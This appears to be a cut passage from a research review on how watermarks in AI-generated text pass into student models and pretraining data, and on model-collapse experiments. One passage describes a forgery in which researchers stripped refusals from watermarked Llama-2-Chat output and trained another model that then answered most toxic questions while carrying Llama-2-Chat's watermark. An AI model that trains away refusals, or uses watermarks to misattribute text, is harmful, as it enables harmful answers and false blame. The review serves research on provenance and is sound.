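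Training adds more variation. The unwatermarked student's score ranged from 75.5 to 78.8 and was lowest with the most data. The Gumbel-max student's score varied by 1.1 points even though it trained on the same 1,991 traces in all three set-ups. TextSeal's lead in all three columns is weak evidence of a benefit, because all its students learned from traces made with the same pair of keys, and those traces may have been good by chance.

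The filter also limits what the test can show. If a watermark made the teacher loop or reach a wrong answer, the researchers usually discarded that trace, so the student didn't train on it. The watermark's damage instead reduced the amount of training data, most visibly for Gumbel-max, which left fewer usable traces.

The students in Gu and colleagues' experiment had no such protection. When their teacher used Gumbel-max with a two-token window, 34 per cent of the three-token sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 3 per cent for the original model. The student trained on that text repeated itself just as much, but the student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text had a rate of only 11 per cent. So a watermark can harm a student through visible faults in the teacher's text, and a developer can remove many of those faults without knowing the key.

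Green lists affected the students' wording too. The original model's text had a perplexity of 11.8, as measured by a larger Llama model. With a boost of 2 and a one-token window, perplexity was 16.5 for the teacher's text and 19.2 for the text of the student trained on it. Training on generated text doesn't have to raise perplexity this way, since a student trained on text watermarked with Kuditipudi and colleagues' distortion-free scheme scored 11.3.

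### A larger test with hundreds of students

Chang and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment on a much larger scale, with the same teacher and student models. They trained 100 students for each of three window lengths, giving every student its own key and 1,900 traces. On GSM8K and Math-500, a harder set of problems, the watermarked students matched a student trained on clean traces.

The watermarked group's average is precise because it includes so many students, but the researchers trained only one clean student for comparison. With three other teachers, the standard deviation between students with different keys was 1.2 to 2.7 points on GSM8K. If clean students vary as much, the one they trained could be several points above or below the average for clean students. Training another twenty clean students would have made this a much stronger test of whether the watermark harms students.

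The experiment shows that students in a realistic setting rarely write text with a detectable watermark. For every window length, Chang and colleagues trained 50 students of each of 24 kinds, and they scored about a million tokens from each student. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the older test, which counts favoured tokens, detected the watermark in 29 per cent of students with a one-token window, 12 per cent with two tokens and 1.3 per cent with three.

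Their new test looks for the trace in a different way:

1. The tester runs the student's answers through a separate small model, called the probe, and calculates how its parameters would have to change to make those answers more likely.
2. The tester does the same with answers from the teacher under the real key and under 999 decoy keys.
3. The tester subtracts the kinds of change that text from ordinary, unwatermarked models also produces.
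4. The tester ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the student's. If the real key comes first, the p-value is one in 1,000.

This test caught 79 per cent of the students with a one-token window and 45 per cent with a three-token window. For SynthID-Text with a three-token window, it caught 78 per cent of 50 students, while the older test caught 4 per cent. The improvement suggests that the watermark causes many small changes in the student's text, most of which a count of favoured tokens misses.

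### A mark that passes through scores

A teacher can also leave a mark on a student that never sees the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback*, the student writes all the answers and the teacher only scores them from 0 to 100. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to write answers that score well.

The mark is a secret set of preferences, such as double over single quotation marks, "So" over "Therefore", or one method of solving a problem over another. If an answer would score at least 60 on its merits, the teacher adds five points if the answer shows the preferred feature and subtracts five if it shows the opposite. Two answers worth 80 points would get 85 and 75 if one showed the preferred feature and the other showed the opposite. The training method compares answers to the same question and adjusts for how widely their scores vary, so a small gap can have a large effect when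 the answers are otherwise equal.

With one preference at a time, the share of correct answers that showed the preferred feature rose by 6 to 65 percentage points compared with students trained on ordinary scores. With four preferences at once, the average rise was 8 to 15 points. In the single-preference tests, the task success rate changed by between −0.3 and +2.1 points. Each setting had four pairs of students matched by random seed, which makes this a better-controlled test of harm than Meta's.

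The researchers then compared eight marked students with a reference group of 100 unmarked models. All eight scored higher than every model in the group, and none of 40 more unmarked models from other families crossed the detection threshold.

This works more like a fixed green list for habits than a text watermark in the usual sense, because the preference doesn't depend on a watermark window. A careful reader might notice a rise of 65 points in one habit. *Asking Back* (2026) describes a related method, in which the provider adds a hidden instruction that makes the teacher behave in a recognisable way, and students trained on its answers inherit the behaviour.

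### Evidence of copying or contamination

Companies that sell access to their models have a commercial reason to want watermarks that pass to students. A competitor can collect a model's answers and train a rival model on them for much less than the original cost. Chang and colleagues point out that such collectors spread their requests over many accounts and resellers, so the company may not notice while it happens. If the rival model inherits the watermark, the company can look for evidence afterwards by querying that model.

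A positive result shows that the rival model trained on text with the company's watermark, but not how its developer got that text. The tests in the Llama experiment could detect watermarked text when it made up 1 to 5 per cent of the training data, which might come from answers people had posted online. The test in *Watermark Basins* is less sensitive. With a three-token window, it did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training traces were watermarked, and it detected over 90 per cent of students only when 75 per cent of the traces were. A positive result from this test is therefore harder to attribute to a few answers posted online.

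The choice of key affects how reliable such a result is. In Chang and colleagues' test, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the typical key wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of unwatermarked models, but the worst of 1,000 keys flagged about a quarter. A company that wanted to accuse a competitor would first have to show that its own key didn't have a high false-positive rate.

People who train models on public or purchased text may see the same property as contamination. They can't check for a watermark without the key or access to the company's detector, and they may end up with a model that looks copied. Their model's text might also be mistaken for the teacher's.

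Gu and colleagues demonstrated that last risk with a forgery. They took watermarked answers from Llama-2-Chat, removed the refusals and trained another model, Alpaca-7B, on the rest. The new model gave harmful answers to 71 per cent of a set of toxic questions, while Llama-2-Chat gave none. When tested for Llama-2-Chat's watermark, the harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002. A detector with a threshold of 1 per cent would attribute most of them to Llama-2-Chat, but one with a threshold of 3 in 100,000 would not attribute a typical answer to it. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark can show that a model wrote a text, but nobody should use it to blame a particular model.

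Their forgery used a green list with a one-token window, which students learn easily. The risk is much smaller with the four-token window used in Google's published experiments. In Gu and colleagues' own tests, a student trained on 164 million tokens of Gumbel-max text with a four-token window wrote passages with a median p-value of 0.3, which is too high for any reasonable detector to flag.

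## Watermarks planted in pretraining data

Chatbot answers that people post online reach later models mainly through pretraining. They make up a small part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and the model trains on most passages only once or a few times. In the distillation experiments, watermarked text made up a much larger share of the student models' training data, often all of it.

The experiments closest to pretraining aimed instead to help dataset owners find out whether an AI developer had trained on their data. An owner can have a language model reword the dataset with a watermark before publishing it, then look for a trace of the watermark's key in the developer's model. Owners choose strong watermarks because they want them to leave a trace.

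### Test questions in ten billion tokens of web text

Benchmark questions sometimes leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such leaks with watermarks. They had Llama-3.1-8B reword the questions of two school science tests, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and 5,000 questions from MMLU, using a different watermark key for each test. The main experiment used a green-list watermark with half the vocabulary on the list, a boost of 4 and a window of two tokens. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words and only one is green, that boost raises the green word's probability from 50 to 98 per cent.

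The researchers then pretrained one-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 10 billion tokens of web text. At even intervals during the middle half of training, they replaced an ordinary batch of text with the reworded questions and their answers. They did this 4, 8 or 16 times, and trained one model without the questions for comparison. The three tests together contained about 500,000 tokens, so 16 copies made up about 0.08 per cent of the training text.

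To look for a trace, they ran the radioactivity test on the watermarked questions. The table gives the p-value and the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5; 53.5% | 0.5; 29.4% | 0.13; 30.6% |
| 4 | 0.001; 57.9% | 0.06; 32.4% | 2 × 10⁻⁶; 35.7% |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶; 63.0% | 3 × 10⁻⁵; 39.3% | Below 10⁻¹²; 40.8% |
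| 16 | Below 10⁻¹²; 71.7% | Below 10⁻¹²; 54.3% | Below 10⁻¹²; 54.0% |

Four copies left a clear trace for two of the three benchmarks. The trace was less clear for ARC-Challenge, which was also the smallest, with 64,000 tokens compared with 325,000 for the MMLU questions, so the detection test had less text to score.

The higher scores come from answers the models had memorised, not from the watermark. Sander and colleagues report scores only on the planted tests, so their experiment can't show whether the watermark harmed the models in other ways. Finding out would require comparing models trained on watermarked and unwatermarked copies of the same questions, on tests that neither group had seen.

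Larger models needed fewer copies to gain about six points on the MMLU questions, with p-values around 10⁻⁵: four copies for a model with a billion parameters, eight for one with 360 million and sixteen for one with 135 million. Today's largest models might need even fewer, but that is a long extrapolation from a billion parameters.

### Memorised passages or a general habit

A model can show traces of a watermark because it has memorised particular watermarked passages, or because it has learned which words the watermark key favours after certain windows of preceding text, wherever those windows occur. Only the second kind of learning would affect what the model writes about other subjects, and the pretraining experiments point mostly to memorisation.

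One sign that the model was recalling the questions is that window length stopped affecting the share of green predictions. In the Llama experiment, short windows left a much stronger trace because they kept recurring in new text. With sixteen copies of ARC-Easy, Sander and colleagues found 53 per cent green predictions whether the window had two tokens, one token or none (a fixed green list). A model recalling a question it has read many times gains nothing from a window that recurs elsewhere. The two-token window gave the strongest evidence, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹ against 10⁻⁶ for the fixed list, because removing repeats left 47,000 predictions to score with the two-token window and only 5,000 with the fixed list.

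*STAMP Your Content* made a more direct check by continuing the pretraining of Pythia-1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included watermarked versions of four test sets. Each version appeared once and made up less than 0.001 per cent of the text. On all four test sets, the model was better at predicting the wording it had trained on than other rewordings of the same questions made with different keys, with p-values between 7 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁶.

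They also watermarked other questions from the same test sets with the same keys, but kept them out of the training data. If the model had learned the keys, it should have predicted these questions better too, but it showed no clear preference, with p-values between 0.15 and 0.56. Reading the training texts once was therefore enough for the model to recognise them, but there was no sign that it had learned a general preference for text watermarked with those keys. With so few questions, the test could have missed a very weak preference.

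The watermark made the texts easier to recognise. When the researchers reworded the questions without a watermark, the evidence was weaker, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.02. They attribute the watermark's effect to slightly more surprising wording, which models tend to memorise better.

### One reading or sixteen

Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of heavy dilution in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*. They used 1,500 documents about invented people and events, so that a model could not learn the same content from other text in the corpus. They had a model reword the documents with a watermark that used a boost of 4 and a two-token window. They then trained models of the Qwen3-1.7B design on 10.49 billion tokens, some from scratch and others starting from the released Qwen model. Each model's training data included half of the documents,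 about 500,000 tokens, between one and sixteen times.

The table gives the range of typical p-values across different ways of spacing the readings, with two watermarked models for each.

| Readings | Watermarked share of training text | Trained from scratch | Continued from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 |
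| 16 | 0.08% | 10⁻⁴⁸ to 10⁻³¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.007 |

After one training pass over the documents, the researchers couldn't distinguish the watermarked models from control models trained on the original documents. Models trained from scratch showed a clear trace of the watermark after eight passes and a very strong one after sixteen. The trace was much weaker in models that continued training from Qwen. Even their low p-values are partly misleading, because one of the two keys also scored high on control models that had never been trained on text watermarked with it.

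The models learned something from the documents after training on them once, but too little of what they learned matched the watermark's key. When the researchers ignored the watermark and measured how well each model predicted the original documents, they could nearly always tell which models had trained on them.

The trace of a watermark may also fade if the model reads the watermarked text early in training. The researchers trained models from scratch and tested them on the exact blocks of text used in training, which makes the test more sensitive. When they moved the single reading from the first of four points in training to the last, the typical p-value fell from 0.13 to 0.0002. With two models per point, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that later unwatermarked text weakens the trace.

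### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have pretrained a model on a corpus with a realistic share of text watermarked with SynthID-Text or a similar commercial scheme. The pretraining experiments planted green-list text instead, and they repeated a few documents many times. A real web crawl contains a huge number of different watermarked documents, and the model trains on each one about once.

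Fewer repeats mean less memorisation, but a model can still read a lot of watermarked text when its share of the corpus is low. If 1 per cent of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens has a watermark, the model reads 100 billion watermarked tokens, more than 12,000 times as many as in the heaviest of these experiments. A common window would then recur under the same key far more often, and a model needs this to learn a general habit.

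A suitable experiment would pretrain several models on web text mixed with a small share of chatbot answers, watermarked for half of the models and unwatermarked for the rest. Comparing the two groups on ordinary benchmarks, with several keys and random seeds, would show whether the watermark does any harm beyond that of the synthetic text itself.

### SynthID-Text in a fine-tuning dataset

Results for SynthID-Text itself come from fine-tuning. *Leave No TRACE* used a model to reword several datasets with SynthID-Text, then fine-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on them. It then looked for traces of the watermark in each model's answers to questions from the dataset.

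One of these models, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on a watermarked version of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. A test for the watermark then gave a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. After the researchers trained the model further on 2.94 million unwatermarked samples from the OpenOrca dataset, the p-value rose to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶. In standard deviations, the signal fell from about 20.6 to 12.5, so it kept about 60 per cent of its strength if both tests scored the same number of tokens.

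The model learned the watermark during fine-tuning, in three passes through an entirely watermarked dataset, before the second stage, which the researchers call continued pretraining. The result shows that a trace can survive a large amount of later training, but it doesn't show that pretraining would create one.

A second model learned from a medical dataset and a dataset of school mathematics problems, each watermarked with a different key. Both traces were very clear (3.2 × 10⁻¹²⁹ and 5.8 × 10⁻⁴⁵), and neither key gave a positive result on answers about the other subject. The mathematics trace was about as strong as when the model had trained on that dataset alone. In the test by Gu and colleagues, mixing two keys weakened each trace by half or more, probably because they used both keys on the same kind of text, whereas medical answers and mathematics solutions share fewer windows.

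The fine-tuned models answered mathematics problems about as well after training on watermarked text as on the originals, with 61 and 61 per cent correct for Llama, 72 and 73 for Phi-3-mini, and 80 and 75 for Qwen2.5-7B. On medical questions, though, Phi-3-mini's answers matched the reference wording much less closely, with a word-overlap score of 0.17 instead of 0.30. The watermark may not be the cause, because the rewording also changed the style of the training answers. Training on a version reworded without a watermark would have separated the two effects.

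### Planted word pairs

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) secretly chose 250 pairs of fairly common words, such as "primarily" and "occurs". They had GPT-5 edit a dataset of 1,000 test questions so that the two words of a pair appeared in the same question more often. This pattern doesn't depend on a watermark window. They then fine-tuned a model on the edited dataset, had it write 20,000 questions, and checked whether the secret pairs occurred together more often than other pairs.

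They also diluted the dataset with 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 abstracts of research papers. The table gives the median p-values for questions from ARC-Challenge.

| Model | No dilution | 3.3% of tokens | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.048 |

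All four models showed a trace at the 5 per cent significance level when marked data made up 3.3 per cent of the fine-tuning tokens. Only the two larger models did when it made up 0.7 per cent.

These models also read the marked questions three times in a short round of fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues leave pretraining for future work. The dilution was milder than it appears from the percentages, because the added text consisted of abstracts and the researchers then asked the models for questions. All the training texts that looked like questions came from the marked dataset.

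### How dilution shrinks a tilt

Simple arithmetic shows what a general habit might look like after pretraining on mixed text. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely after "today was cold and" in unwatermarked text, and that one company's key raises "overcast" to 0.75. If that company's text accounts for 5 per cent of all the places where this choice occurs, the probability in the whole mixture is

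0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.5125

A model that learned the mixture perfectly would write "overcast" one extra time in every 80 such choices. With a second company that also accounts for 5 per cent, the result depends on whether the two keys favour the same word:

| Watermarked text in the mixture | Probability of "overcast" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5000 |
| One company at 5%, favouring "overcast" | 0.5125 |
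| Two companies at 5% each, both favouring "overcast" | 0.5250 |
| Two companies at 5% each, favouring opposite words | 0.5000 |

Unrelated keys agree about as often as they disagree, so the typical shift with two companies is about 0.018, compared with 0.025 if one company accounted for the whole 10 per cent.

Dilution also makes the tilt harder to learn. A shift from 0.50 to 0.75 is twice as large as the random variation once a model has seen about 16 examples of the choice. A shift from 0.50 to 0.5125 takes about 6,400 examples to reach the same ratio.

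Different watermark keys cancel each other out only where they apply to the same windows of text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran a fine-tuning experiment in which watermarked text made up about 6 per cent of the training tokens and each document appeared about sixteen times. They used one, two, four or eight keys, with the watermarked text divided among them. The typical p-value for each key rose from 10⁻⁸⁷ when there was one key to 10⁻²¹ when there were eight.

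With eight keys, the signal fell from about 20 standard deviations to 9.5. Each key had only an eighth of the text to score, which alone would have lowered the signal to about 7. The extra keys therefore don't seem to have weakened what the model learned from each passage. Each document had a single key, and a model that memorises a document also memorises the word choices that key produced in it.

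### What would make the pattern stronger

The shift to 0.5125 is tiny, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold.

Most four-token windows are too rare for a model to learn a small tilt from them. But if a stock phrase occurs millions of times in a corpus, the model can learn even a tilt of 0.0125 quite precisely. More examples make the tilt easier to learn but don't make it larger. Very common phrases also tend to have a predictable next word, which the watermark can do little to change.

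**One dominant provider.** If one company accounted for 40 per cent of the places where a choice occurs, the probability of "overcast" in the example would be 0.60. A company might reach that share in one kind of text long before it reached it across the whole web. Suppose that watermarked text makes up 5 per cent of a corpus but half of its product descriptions. A language model uses all the preceding text, not just the last four tokens, so it could learn a probability near 0.625 for product descriptions and stay close to 0.50 elsewhere. The experiment with planted word pairs, where the researchers asked only for the kind of text they had marked, suggests that an average over the corpus can hide such concentrations.

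If a company never changes its watermark key, every year's text favours the same words after the same window and adds to the same tilt. Replacing the key from time to time changes which words are favoured. If the 40 per cent came in equal parts from four unrelated keys, the typical shift would fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

**Repeated documents.** In the pretraining experiments, watermarked text left a very strong trace when it was repeated and no detectable trace when it was not. A watermarked press release that hundreds of sites copy could therefore leave a stronger trace than hundreds of separate watermarked articles. The model would mostly be memorising the wording, though, and developers who remove duplicate documents for other reasons also remove much of this risk.

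**A fixed list of favoured words.** A scheme like Unigram favours the same words throughout one company's text, so the biases don't cancel out. With a boost of 2 and a 5 per cent share of the corpus, the probability of "overcast" would rise only from 0.5 to 0.519, but it would do so in every fifty-fifty choice against a word off the list. The model could learn this from examples across the whole corpus, instead of needing thousands with the same four preceding tokens.

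Changes to vocabulary can leave a trace in continued pretraining. *LexiMark* (2025) describes a method that marks a dataset by replacing words with others of similar meaning. In Pythia-1B, the largest model tested, the best result was a 96.5 per cent chance that a marked training text would score higher than a text from outside the training data. The chatbot watermarks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem because they use a window.

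## The model collapse experiments

If a watermark in its training data makes a model write "overcast" one extra time in every 80 choices, the model isn't noticeably worse. But people post that model's text too, and later models train on it. If each generation added a little to the bias, the bias could become large after several generations.

Since 2023, researchers have studied what happens when models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, nearly always without a watermark. They found that the models can lose quality and variety, which they call model collapse. Whether this happens, and how fast, depends heavily on what is done with the older training data.

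### How rare words disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

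Shumailov and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text (lower is better). It was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When each generation trained only on the previous one's output, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". If that means perplexity rose to between 54 and 62, it fits the paper's graph, whose scale runs to 60.

The damage was much smaller when each generation's training data included a random 10 per cent of the original text. These models also trained for ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

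The main cause of collapse is that every dataset is finite. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 tokens and each generation's dataset has 10,000 tokens. The chance that the word is missing from the first dataset is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would then give the word a probability of zero, and no later model could recover it. The chance that the word has disappeared rises to 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten.

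This process doesn't consistently make rare words rarer. Those that survive by luck become more common, so a rare word's average frequency over many repetitions stays the same while variety shrinks. Shumailov and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, and the curve eventually narrows to a single point. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, shows that such simple models avoid this narrowing only if the datasets grow fast enough or the old data stay in use.

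Language models can give some probability to words they haven't seen in a particular place, which slows the loss. But they also add errors, because training is imperfect and a model can't represent every pattern in its data. Shumailov and colleagues probably also made the collapse more severe by generating text with beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable one. Beam search avoids unlikely words from the start, whereas ordinary sampling loses them only by chance.

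### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing training data with adding to it, because new text on the web doesn't delete old text. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it.

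With replacement, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. By the eighth round, a 125-million-parameter model was writing words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell at every model size and both temperatures tested. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the "real" data were also synthetic. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping the original data rather than of human writing in particular.

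Models in the accumulation runs also had more data to train on. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers replaced the old data with a growing amount of purely synthetic text. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If T is the number of examples added per generation, d the number of parameters and σ² the noise in the examples, the error after n generations is

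- with replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n
- with accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times its initial value with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. When the data is replaced by a growing synthetic dataset, the error is about 2.9 times its initial value and keeps rising without limit.

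Accumulation works because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its random errors shift the fitted model by 1/n as much as they would alone, and so add 1/n² as much to its squared error. The proof assumes that errors are independent across generations and so partly cancel.

### When more data stops helping

A bounded error can still be a problem if a developer expects more data to keep improving the model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data. For linear regression with plenty of data, they found that the error is approximately

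σ²d/n + p²c²

In this formula, n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. The first term shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't, so the error levels off at p²c². The researchers call this strong collapse, and it can happen with a synthetic share as low as 1 per cent.

This effect is less dramatic than the word "collapse" suggests. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1 per cent adds an error of 0.0001. The ordinary error falls to that size only when there are 10,000 examples per parameter. A share of 10 per cent adds an error of 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 100 examples per parameter.

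The two theorems are compatible because a model can stay usable indefinitely and also stop improving. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit over many generations, and Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it can still fall towards zero as the dataset grows.

Giving synthetic data less weight in training doesn't remove the plateau unless the weight goes to zero. In the theory, a watermark matters only if it changes c², for example if a fixed key moves the synthetic text further from human text.

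The evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters or slightly more, on a mix of short stories and versions of them generated by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly as training data increased. The researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually, but this experiment showed only the slowdown. When trained on synthetic stories alone, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

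### Which assumptions decide the outcome

Researchers also use "collapse" to mean different things. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight definitions in the literature and criticised experiments that assume future models will train only on synthetic text.

Accumulating data makes each dataset larger than the last, so each generation takes more computation to train. To limit this, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) kept all the data in *Collapse or Thrive* but trained each model on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly, without the rapid deterioration seen when new data replaced the old.

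At each stage of the experiment in *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), the newest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers then added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share fell from 100 per cent to about one sixth over six stages. The researchers couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages.

| What happens to the older text | Training text per model | Result |
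|---|---|---|
| New model output replaces it | Fixed | Rapid decline |
| New model output replaces it | Growing | Slower decline |
| It stays, and model output joins it | Growing | Error levels off |
| It stays, but each model reads only a sample | Fixed | Slow decline |
| The newest model rewrites it, and new human text joins it | Growing | Decline by about the sixth stage |

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also propose a remedy. Models tend to assign high probability to text they generated, so training can skip any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. With this change, their models could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. In watermarked text, the skipped tokens are the predictable ones, which a watermark barely affects. The model might therefore learn mainly from tokens where several choices were plausible, which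 is where the watermark is strongest.

### Filters and cultural evolution

Most of these experiments fed raw output back into training, but developers usually select their data. Both selection and the type of text can change the result. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that in a single round of training, rephrased text often helped while textbook-style text often hurt.

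*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared filters over ten generations. It started from a theory about how human languages change as they pass from one group of learners to the next. Learners tend to make a language more regular because regular forms are easier to remember. If they don't also need to communicate with it, the language eventually becomes too simple to express much.

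To see whether models behave similarly, Guo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B write 50,000 passages per generation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them each time. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose to a peak of 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Starting from artificially regular text gave the same pattern, with a peak of 0.54 and a final score of 0.33. The early rise therefore can't come only from removing irregularities in human text.

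The regular structure was sustained when the best 70 per cent of passages were kept. Another model chose these by testing whether a reader could answer questions about a passage, find it consistent and summarise it. Keeping a random 70 per cent didn't sustain the structure, so the usefulness of the selected text seems to matter rather than selection itself.

Such a filter would do little to remove a watermark. "A cold, overcast day" is as clear as "a cold, grey day", so judging text by quality gives no reason to remove the word that the key favours.

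### Social bias over five generations

Measures of average quality can also miss changes in particular behaviours. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, and then five more times on biographies the model had written itself. It tested whether the model recognised men's and women's professions equally well.

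In one version, each synthetic biography began with 30 tokens from a real one, and the score for the gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. In the other version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but had fallen back to 13.5 by the fifth, although other measures of bias remained higher than at the start.

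Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before ordinary measures show serious damage. The first round of the first version supports this, since the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, barely changed. Later rounds don't support it, because MMLU fell from 42 to 32 per cent in that version and to 25 per cent, the level of guessing, in the other. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows only that the biographies became more predictable.

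### The same random numbers in every generation

No published experiment appears to have retrained models over several generations on text with a keyed watermark. The closest is an accidental equivalent that Liu and Han found in vLLM, a popular program for running language models (*Break Step*, 2026).

To choose a token, vLLM gives each candidate a random number and picks the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number. This is another form of Gumbel-max, without a key. If a user sets one random seed for a batch of requests, every text in the batch gets the same series of random numbers, with one set for each token position. If the user keeps that seed for the next generation, the series repeats.

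Liu and Han had StableLM-2-1.6B continue Wikipedia excerpts, kept 2,100 continuations, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. They did this for three generations with four ways of setting the seed, and measured variety by the share of four-word sequences that were distinct.

| Random numbers | At the start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts, repeated every generation | 0.981 | 0.152 |
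| Shared by all texts, new every generation | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| Separate for each text, repeated every generation | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Separate for each text, new every generation | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With the shared, repeated numbers, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, then in 16, then in 577 and finally in all 800. The random numbers happened to favour those words at one position, training made them more probable, and the same numbers favoured them again. The model had also learned to produce the phrase without the shared numbers. When the researchers gave each text its own seed afterwards, 46 per cent still contained it.

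Using a new shared seed in each generation mostly prevented this. But in two of three longer runs, one phrase had spread by the eighth generation, to 15 per cent of texts in one run and 30 per cent in the other. This was probably because later random numbers happened to favour words that earlier training had made more likely.

A text watermark with one key also repeats its random numbers, but under much narrower conditions than in Liu and Han's test. In that test, the numbers depended only on a token's position, so unrelated texts all got the same numbers at the same position. With SynthID-Text, two texts get the same numbers only where the preceding four tokens match. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme, which takes its numbers from a secret list, would be closer to Liu and Han's test if every text started at the same entry.

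The effect was also absent at a temperature of 0.7, where the two models tested lost variety slowly and at about the same rate with or without a shared seed. The results show that repeated random choices can reinforce themselves in training, but not that a commercial watermark would cause this.

The results also distinguish this effect from ordinary collapse, which doesn't require a key or a shared seed. When every text had its own seed, five of the eight models still drifted slowly away from their original style, and the other three became incoherent within three generations.

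The same accident may have happened in some published collapse experiments. The code behind *Collapse or Thrive* sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time under one seed, which returns each continuation 64 times. Liu and Han found that in one set of the study's released data, from Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times. They didn't test how much the duplication affected the study's conclusions.

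### An illustration with one unchanged key

A simple hypothetical calculation illustrates what a repeated watermark could do. It makes three strong assumptions: every generation of models uses the same key, every model learns its training text perfectly, and the key gives "overcast" a score of 1 and "grey" a score of 0 when they follow "today was cold and".

In a one-layer tournament with two candidates, "grey" then wins only if both draws are "grey". If the model gives "overcast" a probability of x, the watermarked text contains it with a probability of

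1 − (1 − x)²

The watermark raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.75. A model trained only on that text learns 0.75 as its ordinary probability, and watermarking its output raises this to 1 − 0.25², or about 0.94. The probability reaches 0.996 in the next generation and tends to 1 as the process repeats.

Human text pulls it back. If 90 per cent of each generation's data is new human text in which the two words are equally common, the next model learns

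0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − (1 − x)²)

The value settles near 0.528, and almost all of the shift comes in the first generation.

The table also includes a case like the accumulation experiments, in which developers keep the original human text and add an equal amount of watermarked output each time, but no new human text.

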